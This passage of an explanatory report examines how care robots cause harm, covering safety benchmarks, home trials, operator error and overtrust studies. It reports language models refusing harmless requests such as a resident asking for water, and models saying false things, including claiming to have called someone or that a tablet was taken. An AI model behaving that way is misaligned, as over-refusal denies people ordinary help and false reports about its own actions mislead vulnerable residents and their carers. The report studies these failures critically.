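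A robot can also cause harm by refusing harmless requests, such as a thirsty resident's request for water. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote all 270 instructions as harmless ones and found that models refused 11.9% of them on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.3%. Within the Claude and Gemini families, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless requests, so making a robot more cautious could have a similar drawback to making a fall detector more sensitive.

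The study's measurements also have limits. GPT models wrote nearly all the instructions and judged the answers, and the researchers checked only 45 of the 19,440 responses by hand. They switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, which may have made some models perform worse than they would in use.

### Failing to see a physical danger

A robot needs little knowledge of physics to refuse to push someone out of bed, but it must also notice dangers that nobody mentions, such as a child with a pill in his mouth.

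Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure how well models judge safety. The first version, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), used text and images. Its score is the share of safety judgements that match those of people (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). Later that year, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added video and the physical limits of a particular robot.

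The new version has three parts. The first has 319 written situations based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case, and the model must identify the likely injury, its severity and whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk. The second part has 287 computer-generated videos, each 5 to 10 seconds long, some of which show an accident developing. In the third, the model receives a picture and a limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and must point to objects the robot can handle safely. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

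| What the model had to do | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury from text | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge from text whether a proposed action makes things safer | 74% correct for the best models |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the best models |
| Respect the robot's physical limits in a picture | Between 38.6% and 75% of responses broke a limit |

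The drop from 92.3% to 74% matters for a robot that acts, because the robot may correctly recognise that an old man is about to slip but choose a response that doesn't help or that makes him more likely to fall.

Jindal and colleagues report that the models were less accurate on video than on text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5, and a smaller one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also had to find the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. An error of that size could mean that a robot acts too late to stop someone from falling. The models were also judging in hindsight, which is probably easier than deciding while the accident happens.

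Smaller models generally did worse. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 20% below GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury. A robot may need a smaller model because it has to respond quickly using its own computer, so robots could do worse than the results for the largest models suggest.

Extra reasoning reduced the number of broken limits, especially for smaller models. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robot model on 200 examples of listing every object and checking each against the limit. The trained model broke fewer limits than any of the major models they tested. However, the training examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may not carry over to a cluttered bedroom.

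The results also call for some caution because Google makes both the test and some of the models tested. It used Gemini and its own video generator to create the test material. This may partly explain why Gemini did relatively well on video. *Gemini Robotics* reports that Google trained its robot-reasoning model on the same kind of examples as those in the first ASIMOV test, so a high score on that test might partly reflect this training.

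In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic along with its new Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to the news site Forkast, ASIMOV-Agentic measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to its tools and asks a person for help when unsure. This is closer to what a care robot needs, since asking would often be the right response to an ambiguous instruction. Google also claims "significant gains" for Gemini Robotics ER 2 in following safety instructions and on a test about closeness to people, but these are its own results, and independent ones would be more convincing.

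### Telling a dependent person something false

A language model produces plausible text, which can be false. Suppose a man with dementia asks his robot, "Have I had my tablet?" The robot has no record either way, but the model answers, "Yes, you had it at eight." He asked because he couldn't remember, so he can't check the answer against his own memory. If he hasn't had the tablet and believes the answer, he misses a dose.

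A robot can also say something false about its own actions. The sentence it speaks and the command it sends are separate pieces of text, and nothing guarantees that they agree. A model might produce "I've called your daughter" without producing the command that places the call. A woman who has fallen may then stop shouting because she thinks help is on its way, which leaves her worse off than if the robot had said nothing.

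Even a low error rate can matter over time. If a companion robot answers 30 factual questions a day and gets 1% wrong (an invented figure), it will say something false about twice a week. Most of these mistakes will be about things like films or the weather, but some may be about its owner's medicine, and she may not be able to tell that those answers are wrong.

Comforting falsehoods are a harder case. If a widow with dementia asks when her husband will be home, "soon" may calm her and "he died last year" may bring the grief back. Human carers face the same choice. A robot could avoid both answers by asking her about him, but its designers need to decide beforehand how it should respond. Otherwise, a model they trained to be agreeable might say "soon" without anyone having chosen that answer.

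The tests above provide little evidence about this weakness, so good scores on them are no reason to trust what a robot tells a resident. None of Nakao and Takemoto's nine categories is about lying to a patient, and they leave psychological manipulation of vulnerable patients to future work. ASIMOV concerns physical danger. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes rules for safe conversation, but these are aimed at things like hate speech, sexual content and the release of personal information. A robot could follow all of them and still make up a dose of medicine.

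### How well a text test predicts what a robot does

A text-only test of the model can make a robot look more dangerous than it is. The arm may be unable to perform a movement the model commands, or other software or a nurse may stop it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes layers of safeguards, with the model's reasoning about safety at the top and functions such as collision avoidance below.

But the test can also make the robot look safer than it is. Azeem and colleagues told the chatbots that they would receive accurate descriptions of what the cameras saw, and Nakao and Takemoto assumed that every robot skill would work. If a model recognises 92% of the dangers described to it, but the camera software describes only 80% of the dangers in the room, the robot will recognise about 74% of them (0.92 × 0.80), and it may still fail to act on some of those. Nakao and Takemoto also cite evidence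 that models refuse harmful requests less reliably when they have to answer in a fixed command format, as many robots require. Many chatbot tests don't use such a format, though theirs did.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, makes a related criticism of ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark checks how a model behaves under test conditions, but it does not certify the whole robot or determine what that robot may do at a particular site. This seems right, because the same model could be fairly safe in a tabletop companion and dangerous in a machine that lifts people.

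How well a text test predicts harm also depends on the type of harm. It is a weak guide to whether a robot will hit someone or crush a hand, because so much depends on the cameras, the arm and whatever might stop the movement. Even so, extra safeguards offer only limited reassurance. Google DeepMind's robot models are designed to stop work when a person enters their area, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

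A text-only test can show most of what would happen when a robot makes a false statement, because the robot only has to say the words. If a model in a test wrongly tells a man that he has taken his tablet, a robot with the same model and the same information would probably tell him so too. Much the same is true of ignoring an alarm, because collision avoidance cannot make a stationary robot respond.

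## How can the choices of operators and users make a robot harmful?

A care robot with good software can still cause harm because of what people do with it. A manager might buy it for a job it cannot do, a nurse might enter the wrong dose, or a tired carer might switch off its alarm. Few of these people intend harm, and many never learn that they made a mistake.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

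The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. Suppose a robot watches a woman's bed at night and alerts a carer if she gets up. At 2:00 she gets up and falls, but no alert comes because the carer has turned it off. That could have happened in four ways:

- A slip is an action that doesn't go as planned, often because of a moment's inattention. The carer meant to turn off the alert in room 12, where she was washing someone, but touched room 21 on the screen.
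- A lapse is a failure of memory. She paused the alert to change the woman's sheets, another resident called, and she forgot to turn it back on.
- A mistake is an action that goes as planned although the plan is wrong. She turned the alert off because she believed the robot would notice a fall on its rounds anyway, but it can't detect falls.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or a safe practice. She knew the alert had to stay on, but it had woken the woman four times and she wanted her to get some sleep.

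Only the violation is intentional, because only then did the carer know she was doing something she shouldn't. The carer who made the mistake also meant to turn off the alert, but she thought it was safe. Even the carer who broke the rule didn't want anyone to fall. Turning off the alert to hurt the woman would be deliberate misconduct rather than a violation.

The robot's log might show the same entry, such as "alert off, 1:40", whether someone turned the alert off by accident (a slip) or on purpose (a violation). The difference matters for preventing the next fall, because larger buttons might prevent the slip but not the violation.

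### Choices over a robot's life

Some of the choices that lead to harm are made when a care home buys a robot. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* lists two Japanese machines that help move people from a bed to a wheelchair, each costing just under a million yen. The SASUKE suits people who are 140 to 180 cm tall and weigh up to 120 kg, while the Hug supports up to 100 kg. If a care home buys the Hug and later admits a man who weighs 110 kg, his carers shouldn't use it on him. They may also have nobody to help them lift him by hand, if the manager expected the machine to replace a second carer.

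A robot's high price can lead employers to want it used where it doesn't fit. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) asked German nurses about a robot being developed to turn and hold bedridden patients. One nurse worried about pressure from an employer who had paid a lot for the robot and so felt that "it ought to be used".

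A buyer can also overlook how much supervision a robot needs. *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?* by Menon and Holthaus describes the Care-O-bot 4, a mobile robot that can have two arms. It has laser sensors around its base but none at the arm joint, where it could crush someone's hand, so someone has to watch it constantly when it uses its arms around people. A care home that buys the robot to free up staff would still need a staff member to supervise it at those times.

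Next, someone has to choose the alarm settings. In the earlier fall-detector example, if each of the nearly six daily false alarms takes five minutes to check, a carer spends about half an hour a day on them, so staff might understandably choose a less sensitive setting. That setting may then stay in place after it is no longer needed. For example, staff might make the alarm in room 9 less sensitive because the man there thrashes about in his sleep, then forget to change it back when he moves out and a frail woman moves in.

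A robot can repeat a small mistake in its medication data many times, whereas a nurse who hands out one extra tablet makes a single error. For example, people with rheumatoid arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. If a nurse sets up a methotrexate reminder and leaves the menu on "daily", the robot will repeat the error every morning until somebody notices, and the resident has little reason to doubt the reminder.

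Menon and Holthaus warn that an inexperienced user could set medication reminders at the wrong times or too often, or tell the robot to wait in another room, where it can't observe the person it is supposed to watch. They cite software that checks whether the behaviours people define conflict with each other. This would help if one instruction sent the robot to the kitchen and another kept it by the bed, but it would miss a harmful instruction that conflicts with no other, such as a reminder to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly.

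Remote operators also choose how fast a robot moves. Suppose a daughter steers a telepresence robot through her mother's care home at 0.5 metres per second. The picture reaches her 0.3 seconds late, she takes 0.7 seconds to react, and her command takes another 0.3 seconds to arrive. If someone steps out of a doorway, the robot travels for 1.3 seconds, or 65 cm, before it starts to brake. To keep that distance below 30 cm, she would have to drive at no more than about 0.23 metres per second (0.3 / 1.3), which feels very slow in a long corridor.

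A remote operator also sees less than she would in the room. At a distance of half a metre, a camera with a 60-degree view shows a strip 58 cm wide. A man with a walking frame beside the robot is out of view, so she may knock his frame when she turns the robot. Operators can cope with a delay by moving the robot a little and then waiting for the picture to catch up. This works in a corridor, but not when the robot is supporting part of someone's weight.

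Somebody also has to keep the robot working. One relative in the German study expected that someone would have to check it every morning and charge it. If a carer unplugs the charger to use a vacuum cleaner and forgets to plug it back in, the robot may stop at 3 a.m., during the night shift.

Residents may also try to help a robot that is having trouble. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026) describes how 17 adults aged 20 to 34 played noughts and crosses against a humanoid robot that sometimes dropped its balls or failed to grasp them. Some of them stepped in to help, and the players did much of the work of correcting these failures. No one was hurt, but an eighty-year-old who bends down to pick up a ball might lose her balance.

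Finally, people may ignore a robot's warnings. For example, a lifting robot might show "check strap" before every lift, whether or not the strap is loose. A carer who has found the strap tight 200 times will probably press "continue" out of habit without looking, even though this breaks a rule.

### How short staffing and house rules shape these choices

A carer's choice can look careless when she had no good alternative. If a care home's rules require two people for every lift but the manager puts only one on the night shift, she must either break the rule or leave a resident in a wet bed. James Reason called such arrangements latent conditions. They can exist for years before combining with someone's slip or violation to cause an accident.

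For *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 nursing assistants in Chengdu, China, between September and November 2025. Five of the 18 care homes they invited agreed to take part, and managers at those homes helped identify suitable staff. Each interview lasted 20 to 40 minutes.

The working conditions they recorded would make slips and lapses likely with any machine. Fifteen of the 31 worked at least 12 hours a day, and 25 had only four days off a month. One said that staff check rooms every two hours at night, and another said that they couldn't keep up at night with residents who secretly lower their bed rails.

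A robot could make this worse if managers count it as staff. One assistant, who looks after seven or eight residents, was sure that he would have to take on more if robots came. If he went from eight residents to 12, his time for each would fall from 7.5 minutes per hour to five. Unless the robot saved him those 2.5 minutes per resident, he would have less time to notice when it goes wrong. Six of the eight patients and relatives whom Nielsen and colleagues interviewed also raised the robot's effect on staffing. But the nurses, who could each name up to three issues as the most important, named safety ten times, the effort of using the robot eight times and staffing once.

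An employer's rules also affect whether anyone finds out about an error. One assistant in Chengdu said that her employer had fined both her and the colleague training her before she knew they had broken a rule. Another described managers who talk through errors with staff and retrain them. If a carer sets up a robot wrongly and expects a fine, she might not report the mistake, and the next shift would then use the same wrong setting.

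Handovers can cause similar problems even when staff don't fear punishment. A third assistant said that each assistant looks after the same residents until those residents die, and knows little about the others. When an assistant has the day off, there may be nobody at work who knows why a resident's alarm has an unusual setting.

These interviews are good evidence of what worries care staff, but they can't show how often robots cause harm. Only four of the 31 interviewees had used a robot, and 15 knew about robots only from news or social media. One had seen a video of a robot hitting an old person and didn't know whether it was real. An and colleagues say their counts of who raised each concern don't measure how common the concerns are.

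*Issues in applications of nursing care robots* is weaker evidence about care work, because its participants were seven students on a care course in Japan who filled in a questionnaire after trying robots in an exhibition hall for about 90 minutes. They were imagining problems rather than reporting accidents. Their answers mention the high cost ten times, the need for charging seven times, the robots' failure to understand dialect four times, accidents with cords three times and the danger of an unstable network twice. These are counts of comments, so the same student may be counted more than once.

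### When the user gives the wrong instruction

One of the Chengdu assistants described a man who "wants to stand up, but says 'sit down' instead", and asked whether a robot could understand that. A human carer would see him lean forward and push on the armrests. A robot that relied only on his words might press him back into the chair. But if it relied only on his movements, it could start lifting him when he was just reaching for his glasses.

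In Reason's terms, the man has made a slip, because he knows what he wants but says the wrong word. A woman with dementia who asks for her coat because she is late for work, 30 years after she retired, has made a mistake, because she says what she means but her plan rests on a false belief. A robot could help the man by working out what he meant. But a robot that understood the woman's request perfectly might still bring her coat and open the front door, and she might walk out into a winter night.

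The robot could ask the man, "Do you want to stand up?" Asking takes only a few seconds while he is sitting, but once he is halfway up, he has to wait on weak legs for the next question. So it is better for the robot to settle any doubt before it starts to lift him. Even then, he might say "yes" to whatever it asks.

Another assistant pointed out that a wrong instruction might not matter much if the robot only had to fetch something, but could have terrible consequences in a more serious task. The seriousness of the task seems a sensible basis for deciding when the robot should check an instruction, and this approach would avoid insulting residents who know their own minds.

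A correct instruction can also become unsafe while the robot carries it out. The assistant who described the man in the chair also feared that a robot helping someone put on trousers might break a bone, because it would keep following the instruction without judging whether the person's leg could bend. A carer who gives such an instruction and then leaves the room is relying on the robot to make that judgement, which it may not be able to do.

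### Following a robot that is wrong

People sometimes do what a robot tells them even after they have seen it fail. Robinette, Li and colleagues demonstrated this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. According to Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, a hidden researcher steered the robot and sometimes made it enter the wrong room and circle twice before reaching the meeting room. While the volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an unfamiliar exit instead of the way the volunteer had come in.

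All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had just guided 13 of them badly. But 13 people is a small sample. If one person in five would normally refuse to follow such a robot, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.8 to the power of 13) that none of the 13 would refuse.

Following the robot wasn't necessarily foolish. Gizmodo Australia points out that people may have thought it knew the best exit, for instance because the fire was near the other one. That explanation is less convincing for a follow-up in which the robot directed six people towards a dark room with furniture partly blocking the door. Two squeezed past a couch and went in, two stayed with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six later said they wouldn't trust the robot again.

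Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. No robot works perfectly, so in practice robots must give people a clear sign. An experimenter had told some of the volunteers that the robot had broken down, but Gizmodo Australia reports that everyone at least began to follow it in the emergency. Telling people about a fault a few minutes earlier may therefore not be enough.

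Maha Salem and colleagues had tested a situation closer to home care a year earlier, in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. Each of 40 participants arrived for lunch with a friend but found only the friend's robot. The robot behaved normally for some participants and erratically for others. It then made odd requests, such as asking them to pour orange juice into a plant pot, throw away unopened letters or log into someone's password-protected laptop. Almost 90% did as it asked, according to the University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*. Participants rated the erratic robot as less trustworthy but were about as likely to obey it, although their willingness to obey did depend on the request.

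Later studies had less uniform results. Robohub's *In automation we trust* describes 72 trials in which Serena Booth had a knee-high robot ask people to let it into a student residence. People who felt threatened by the robot were as likely to let it in as those who didn't. But one person ran away and called security, and another ignored the robot and used a different door. In *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, Kannan, Yu and colleagues (2018) adapted Salem's idea for three groups and found no significant difference in how trustworthy people thought the robot was. Their sample was small, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

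People do not always trust or follow robots, however. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made errors before, according to the Georgia Tech account quoted on Schneier on Security. Later evacuation research found that people tended to follow a crowd rather than a robot's directions. In a care home, a resident might likewise copy the other residents instead of doing what the robot tells her.

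None of these experiments tested people who need care. Robinette's volunteers, who were mostly college students, and Salem's participants knew they were in a study, so they may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. A resident who depends on a robot every day might trust it more because it has usually been right, or less because she has seen it fail more often. Still, the experiments show that healthy adults sometimes follow a robot's instructions even after seeing it fail once, which is a reason not to rely on residents to catch its errors.

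### Ignoring a robot that is right

A resident can also come to harm by ignoring a robot's good warning. Designers of care robots often want people to keep doing things for themselves, so the robot reminds someone to turn off the oven but doesn't turn it off. The reminder reduces the risk of fire only if the person acts on it. In their 2019 position paper, Menon and Holthaus argue that a robot's manners can affect whether the person does.

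Menon and Holthaus define a robot's "social credibility" as how well it follows the social norms of the place where it works. A robot loses credibility if it interrupts too often, comes too close or follows someone into the bathroom. If its credibility falls below what they call the disengagement threshold, people may switch the robot off or ignore it. They may also mistake a warning about the oven for a malfunction and try to fix the robot while the oven is still on.

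This creates a problem for urgent warnings, since a robot has to interrupt to report a fire. Menon and Holthaus propose that it save its interruptions for when they matter, for example by waiting to offer a drink when its credibility is low. That might keep a resident listening, but it could also harm someone who forgets to drink.

Menon and Holthaus report no experiment of their own and rely partly on evidence from other fields. For example, drivers found a speed warning irritating and wanted to be able to turn it off, even though they agreed that it was useful. Menon and Holthaus also accept that people can trust an alarm system without seeing it as social. People leave a building when a smoke alarm sounds, even though the alarm isn't polite. One could therefore object that people may stop listening to a robot mainly because it interrupts them for no good reason, whether or not it does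 so politely.

In *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian tested the argument directly with 30 people in the same Hertfordshire house. While the participants solved sudoku puzzles, a robot interrupted them with warnings, first that the oven was on, then twice that some power sockets were on, and finally that another robot was overheating. They could act on the warnings or carry on with the puzzle.

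The robot was polite to 15 of them. It approached from the front, kept a suitable distance and said "Excuse me?" It approached the other 15 from behind, passed too close and said "Hey!" It greeted them with "Another one, then." The hazard warnings were worded the same for both groups.

People tended to respond more often to the polite robot, especially at the second warning about the sockets. When they got up, they nearly always dealt with the hazard. Some people with the rude robot got up to look but left things switched on, and those who did turn off the sockets took longer on average. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Holthaus and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and the trend as indicative.

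The rude robot's feedback could also explain the trend. It said "Good." after each warning even if the person had done nothing, while the polite robot said nothing in that case. Someone who ignored the first warning about the sockets and heard "Good." might reasonably have concluded that ignoring the next one was fine too. The experiment also changed the robot's words, position and distance at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

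Menon's later guidance for social care, *Considering human/machine interactions*, says that an experimental study had "demonstrated" the link between credibility, engagement and safety. "Demonstrated" is too strong a word for a trend among 30 people. The idea is plausible, and making a robot polite takes little effort, but the evidence is too weak to assume that politeness will get a resident to turn off the oven.

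The sudoku players ignored some of the warnings, while everyone in the main evacuation experiment followed the robot. The situation probably explains this difference more than manners do. The people in the smoke had to leave anyway, and following the robot was easy. The sudoku players had to stop playing several times for hazards that not all of them considered serious. Daily life with a care robot is usually more like the sudoku task, so a resident might ignore its reminders for months and still follow it the wrong way in a fire.

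## How can the surroundings make a robot harmful?

A care robot can fail in a dark or cluttered room even if everyone uses it correctly. The room is usually a triggering condition for a weakness the robot already had, and another robot might cope well in the same room.

A woman in Milan came home after a few days away and found her robot switched off in the middle of a room. Luperto, Romeo and colleagues (2022) traced the problem through the robot's log in *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots*. The robot had lost contact with its charging station and was trying to dock again, but the flat was completely dark. It could still steer with its laser scanner, which provides its own light, but it needed its camera to find a marker on top of the station. Unable to dock, it eventually shut down to protect its battery.

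A lamp would have prevented this failure, and a docking method that used the laser might have too. The team designed a motion-sensor light for the charging station, but the pandemic stopped them from installing it. Nobody was home when the failure happened, but if someone had been asleep in the next room, the robot couldn't have come when they called.

### What each feature of a home can defeat

Poor light mainly affects cameras, and too much light can be as bad as too little. A person sitting in front of a bright window may appear to the camera as a dark outline with no visible face. Many depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in a picture, project infrared light into the room, and strong sunlight can keep them from detecting it.

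Shiny surfaces can cause trouble for laser scanners, which measure distance from the light that bounces back. A mirror or polished floor can send the beam off in another direction. A glass door lets most of it through, so the robot may treat the door as open space. Many scanners also sweep only one flat plane. If that plane is 20 cm above the floor, the scanner detects the legs of a table but not the edge of the tabletop. In *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes*, Vincze and Bajones describe this as a general problem in homes, where furniture sticks out at many heights. Their own robot, Hobbit, used depth cameras instead.

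A threshold can stop a small robot, and a loose rug can make its wheels slip. Many robots estimate how far they have travelled by counting wheel turns, so slipping makes them overestimate the distance. The Hobbit team laid rubber ramps over thresholds and sometimes taped them down. The ramps helped the robot, but an older person who shuffles could trip on one.

Clutter can also make a robot lose track of where it is. The Milan robot compared its laser readings with a map it had made at installation, so chairs that people moved later no longer matched the map. One robot in Spain lost its position 79 times in 1,337 metres, about once every 17 metres. Most of the serious errors happened in a room with a dining table and several chairs.

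Narrow doors leave a robot little room for error. The Hobbit robot was 56 cm wide and some Swedish doors were only 70 cm, which leaves 7 cm on each side if the robot is centred. If its software required a 10 cm safety gap, the robot could not get through these doors and would be unable to reach someone who fell in the room beyond.

Noise interferes with speech recognition, and distance makes the problem worse because the speaker's voice is quieter when it reaches the robot, while noise near the robot, such as a running tap, stays just as loud. In open space, speech from three metres away is about 30 decibels quieter than speech from ten centimetres, roughly the distance between a phone and its user's mouth. Echoes make the difference smaller indoors.

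People can block a robot's path or confuse it about whom it is serving. One man in the Milan study reported that his robot was standing motionless in the middle of the room, but he was blocking its way to the charging station while he watched it. Several others had the same experience and thought the robot was broken. If a robot's camera detects only that someone is there, the robot might give a medicine reminder to a visitor.

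Pets can mislead a robot in a similar way. Simple motion sensors react to anything warm that moves, and many cannot tell a large dog from a person. If a woman lies unconscious in her bedroom while her dog wanders around the kitchen, the system may register her as up and moving. The Milan study can't show how often this would happen, because Luperto and colleagues accepted only homes without pets, rugs or stairs.

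### The Hobbit trials

The Hobbit trials put robots into more varied homes. Eighteen older people in Austria, Greece and Sweden each had a robot for about three weeks, for a total of 371 days. Hobbit had one arm and a touchscreen and cost about €15,000. It could come when called, pick things up from the floor, search for objects and offer games and exercises. According to Bajones (2023), *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*, its main functions were to prevent and detect falls. No researcher stayed with the users, who could choose how to use the robot.

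The team was already publishing results from these trials in 2016. Software for recognising speech and objects has improved greatly since then, but doors and thresholds have hardly changed.

Hobbit's navigation succeeded 98% of the time, which Vincze and Bajones describe as acceptable, but at ten journeys a day it would still fail about once every five days. The robot failed to detect objects about half the time, which was clearly not acceptable. This could matter for safety, because one reason to clear the floor is to stop people tripping. Someone who assumes that the robot has cleared the floor may not look for a slipper it missed.

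Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, in *Log Data Analysis of Long-Term Household Trials*, counted how often users started and cancelled each command. Adding up their figures for all 18 homes gives the following totals:

| Command | Started | Cancelled | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the robot | 2,458 | 1,261 | 51% |
| Pick up an object | 592 | 543 | 92% |

These figures include cancelled commands that may not have failed. The log counted a command as cancelled if the user started another before it had finished, or if the robot broke off to do something of its own, such as leaving to recharge during a game. It also didn't record whether the robot had grasped anything. Still, when 92% of pick-up commands end early, it is hard to believe that the function worked well for most people.

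The logs also show that when people reached for the touchscreen, Hobbit often mistook the movement for a gesture that meant "come closer". Hobbit normally stopped 30 cm from the user, so a false detection could have reduced that safety distance just as they were leaning towards the robot.

The record is incomplete because a bug stopped the logging without warning. By the time the team noticed, they had lost data for 119 of the 371 days. They recovered data for 36 of those days but couldn't tell how much was still missing. If someone had been hurt on one of the other 83 days, the team could not have used the database to find out why.

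Only one user ended the trial because of the robot's behaviour. The robot left its charging station for no apparent reason and without explanation, and after the second time the user no longer felt safe. Vincze and Bajones don't say what caused it. They conclude that people care more about predictable behaviour than about whether a robot always succeeds. One user is weak evidence for that, but it fits another user's complaint that "I do not always understand what it is doing."

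### Ten homes in Italy and Spain

Luperto and colleagues ran a longer trial between September 2019 and April 2020 with ten people, five in Milan and five in Badajoz, Spain. Their average age was 75, all lived alone and none had a cognitive impairment. Each had a robot for 10 to 23 weeks, for a combined total of 132 weeks. The robot would look for the person and then give a reminder, ask a question or ask them to step on a scale.

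In the laboratory, navigation, docking and speech recognition had all succeeded well over 90% of the time. The team then tested the robot for nine days in a flat in Milan, where it made 116 visits to the resident. Only three visits failed badly enough that someone had to step in, but the robot also failed to dock 22 times. It often stopped very close to the resident to make conversation easier. Because the flat was cluttered and the resident was usually sitting at a table or on the sofa, the robot then needed difficult manoeuvres to get back to its charging station. The team had seen trouble with narrow passages in the laboratory but had greatly underestimated how often it would happen in a home.

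In the main trial, the robots travelled almost 14 km and lost their position 455 times, about once every 30 metres. They didn't collide with anyone or damage any furniture, probably in part because the team had made them slow and cautious. But this caution also made them more likely to get stuck. That seems a good trade-off for a robot that asks people to weigh themselves, but it would be a worse one for a robot that someone relies on to come when they fall.

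The study reports a success rate of 86%, but this leaves out 232 visits that the robots either never started or broke off. The robots completed 1,130 of the 1,539 visits the system requested, or 73%. Luperto and colleagues count these 232 visits as a good outcome, because the system detected that conditions were wrong and rescheduled the visits for a later day. That delay is reasonable for a weigh-in, but not for a heart tablet that has to be taken the same day.

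When the robots had to search for someone, they succeeded about 76% of the time. The study can't separate the causes of the failures, but several are plausible. The ethics committee had barred the robots from bathrooms for privacy and safety, and some users kept them out of other rooms too. The motion sensors used to guide the search could also miss a person who sat still at a table, so they might miss someone who had fainted. If no sensor detected the user in any room, the system treated them as out and cancelled visits to them unless they called for help, which an unconscious person can't do.

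Narrow spaces were still a problem in more recent work. In *When to Explain*, Love, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) had a Stretch RE2 fetch objects for eight people, with an average age of 82, in their own homes. The Stretch RE2 is an earlier relative of the robot in the New Hampshire trial. The researchers staged two failures for each person, one in grasping an object and one in reaching a room, so the study doesn't measure how often the robot would fail on its own. But the robot also tended to get stuck in tight spaces, which was not staged.

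The participants' reactions suggest how a delay that is harmless in itself could lead to an injury. One person found the robot so slow that they were about to get the mug themselves. Another wanted the robot to report what had blocked its way, so that someone could go and look. Either reaction could lead a person who is unsteady on their feet to make a trip the robot was meant to spare them, and in the second case they would be walking toward an obstacle.

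### When several conditions coincide

Some failures happen only when several ordinary conditions occur together. At midnight one night, a microphone in a man's flat in the Milan trial wrongly detected a call for help. The robot searched for him for about half an hour but couldn't reach him because he was asleep behind a closed bedroom door. On its way back, it got stuck at another door, which was half closed, and asked aloud for help, which woke him. He cancelled the task and went back to bed, leaving the robot where it was. Two hours later its battery was nearly empty, so it woke him again, and he took it back to its charging station.

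The robot got an old man out of bed twice in the dark for no reason, though he wasn't hurt. Luperto and colleagues had designed and tested responses to a false call, to a user the robot couldn't reach and to activity at night, but only one at a time.

Their earlier tests would probably have missed this because they were too short. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a microphone detects a false call on one night in 100, the bedroom door is closed on one night in two, and another door is half closed on one night in five. If these are independent, all three coincide on one night in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2). A nine-day test then has less than a 1% chance of including such a night, compared with about 60% for the main trial's 132 weeks (924 nights).

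The incident would have been more serious if the call had been real. The microphones produced so many false calls that the team had the robot find the person and confirm the request before the system phoned a carer. This step protects carers from false alarms, but a closed door could then delay help for someone lying behind it.

*Expect the Unexpected* (2021) argues that better design will never remove all such surprises, because assistive robots work in changing places among people whose goals and abilities also change. In its example, an 85-year-old named Maggie is in a shopping mall when her robot stops recognising obstacles while carrying things that she can't carry herself. She doesn't know what is wrong, and the robot can't diagnose the fault. The paper recommends preparing the people around the robot as well as the machine, for example by arranging for a security guard to store the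 robot or for Maggie's daughter to collect them both. The paper argues for this approach without testing it, but the midnight incident supports its premise.

### When a robot has learned its movements from examples

The robots in these trials mostly followed rules that people had written. Some newer robot arms instead use a controller trained on recordings of successful movements. It receives camera pictures and an instruction, and produces the arm's next movement. If the camera was in the same place in every recording, the controller may have learned to depend on that position without anyone intending it.

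Two tests published in October 2025 measured this kind of dependence using LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* changed the camera position, lighting, background, layout of objects, wording of the instruction, starting position of the arm and amount of sensor noise. Modest changes to the camera or the arm's starting position could reduce the models' success rate from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction had little effect because the models largely ignored it.

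In *LIBERO-PRO*, models that succeeded on more than 90% of the standard tasks fell to 0% when the researchers changed things like the objects, their positions and the instructions. Some models still made the usual grasping movement after the researchers had replaced the target object.

A cleaner in a care home might knock a robot's camera a few degrees to one side while wiping it. If the robot's controller depends on the camera's old position, the gripper may close next to a cup of tea and tip it into someone's lap. If the controller also largely ignores instructions, telling the robot "the other cup" may not help.

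The simulated tasks resemble care only loosely. They include no person who might lean forward at the wrong moment, and few objects that are soft or awkward to handle, like a blanket or a sleeve. A real bedroom could be harder. But a maker could train its controller in many different rooms and with many camera positions, and models may have improved in the year since these tests. The percentages can't predict how often a care robot would spill tea, but they are a good reason to distrust a high score from a test that kept everything in place.

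### When the robot depends on services outside the home

A robot's surroundings also include its internet connection and the company that runs its software. The robots in Italy and Spain were idle 98% of the time, and most of the critical problems users reported came from unexpected events during idle periods, such as a power or internet failure.

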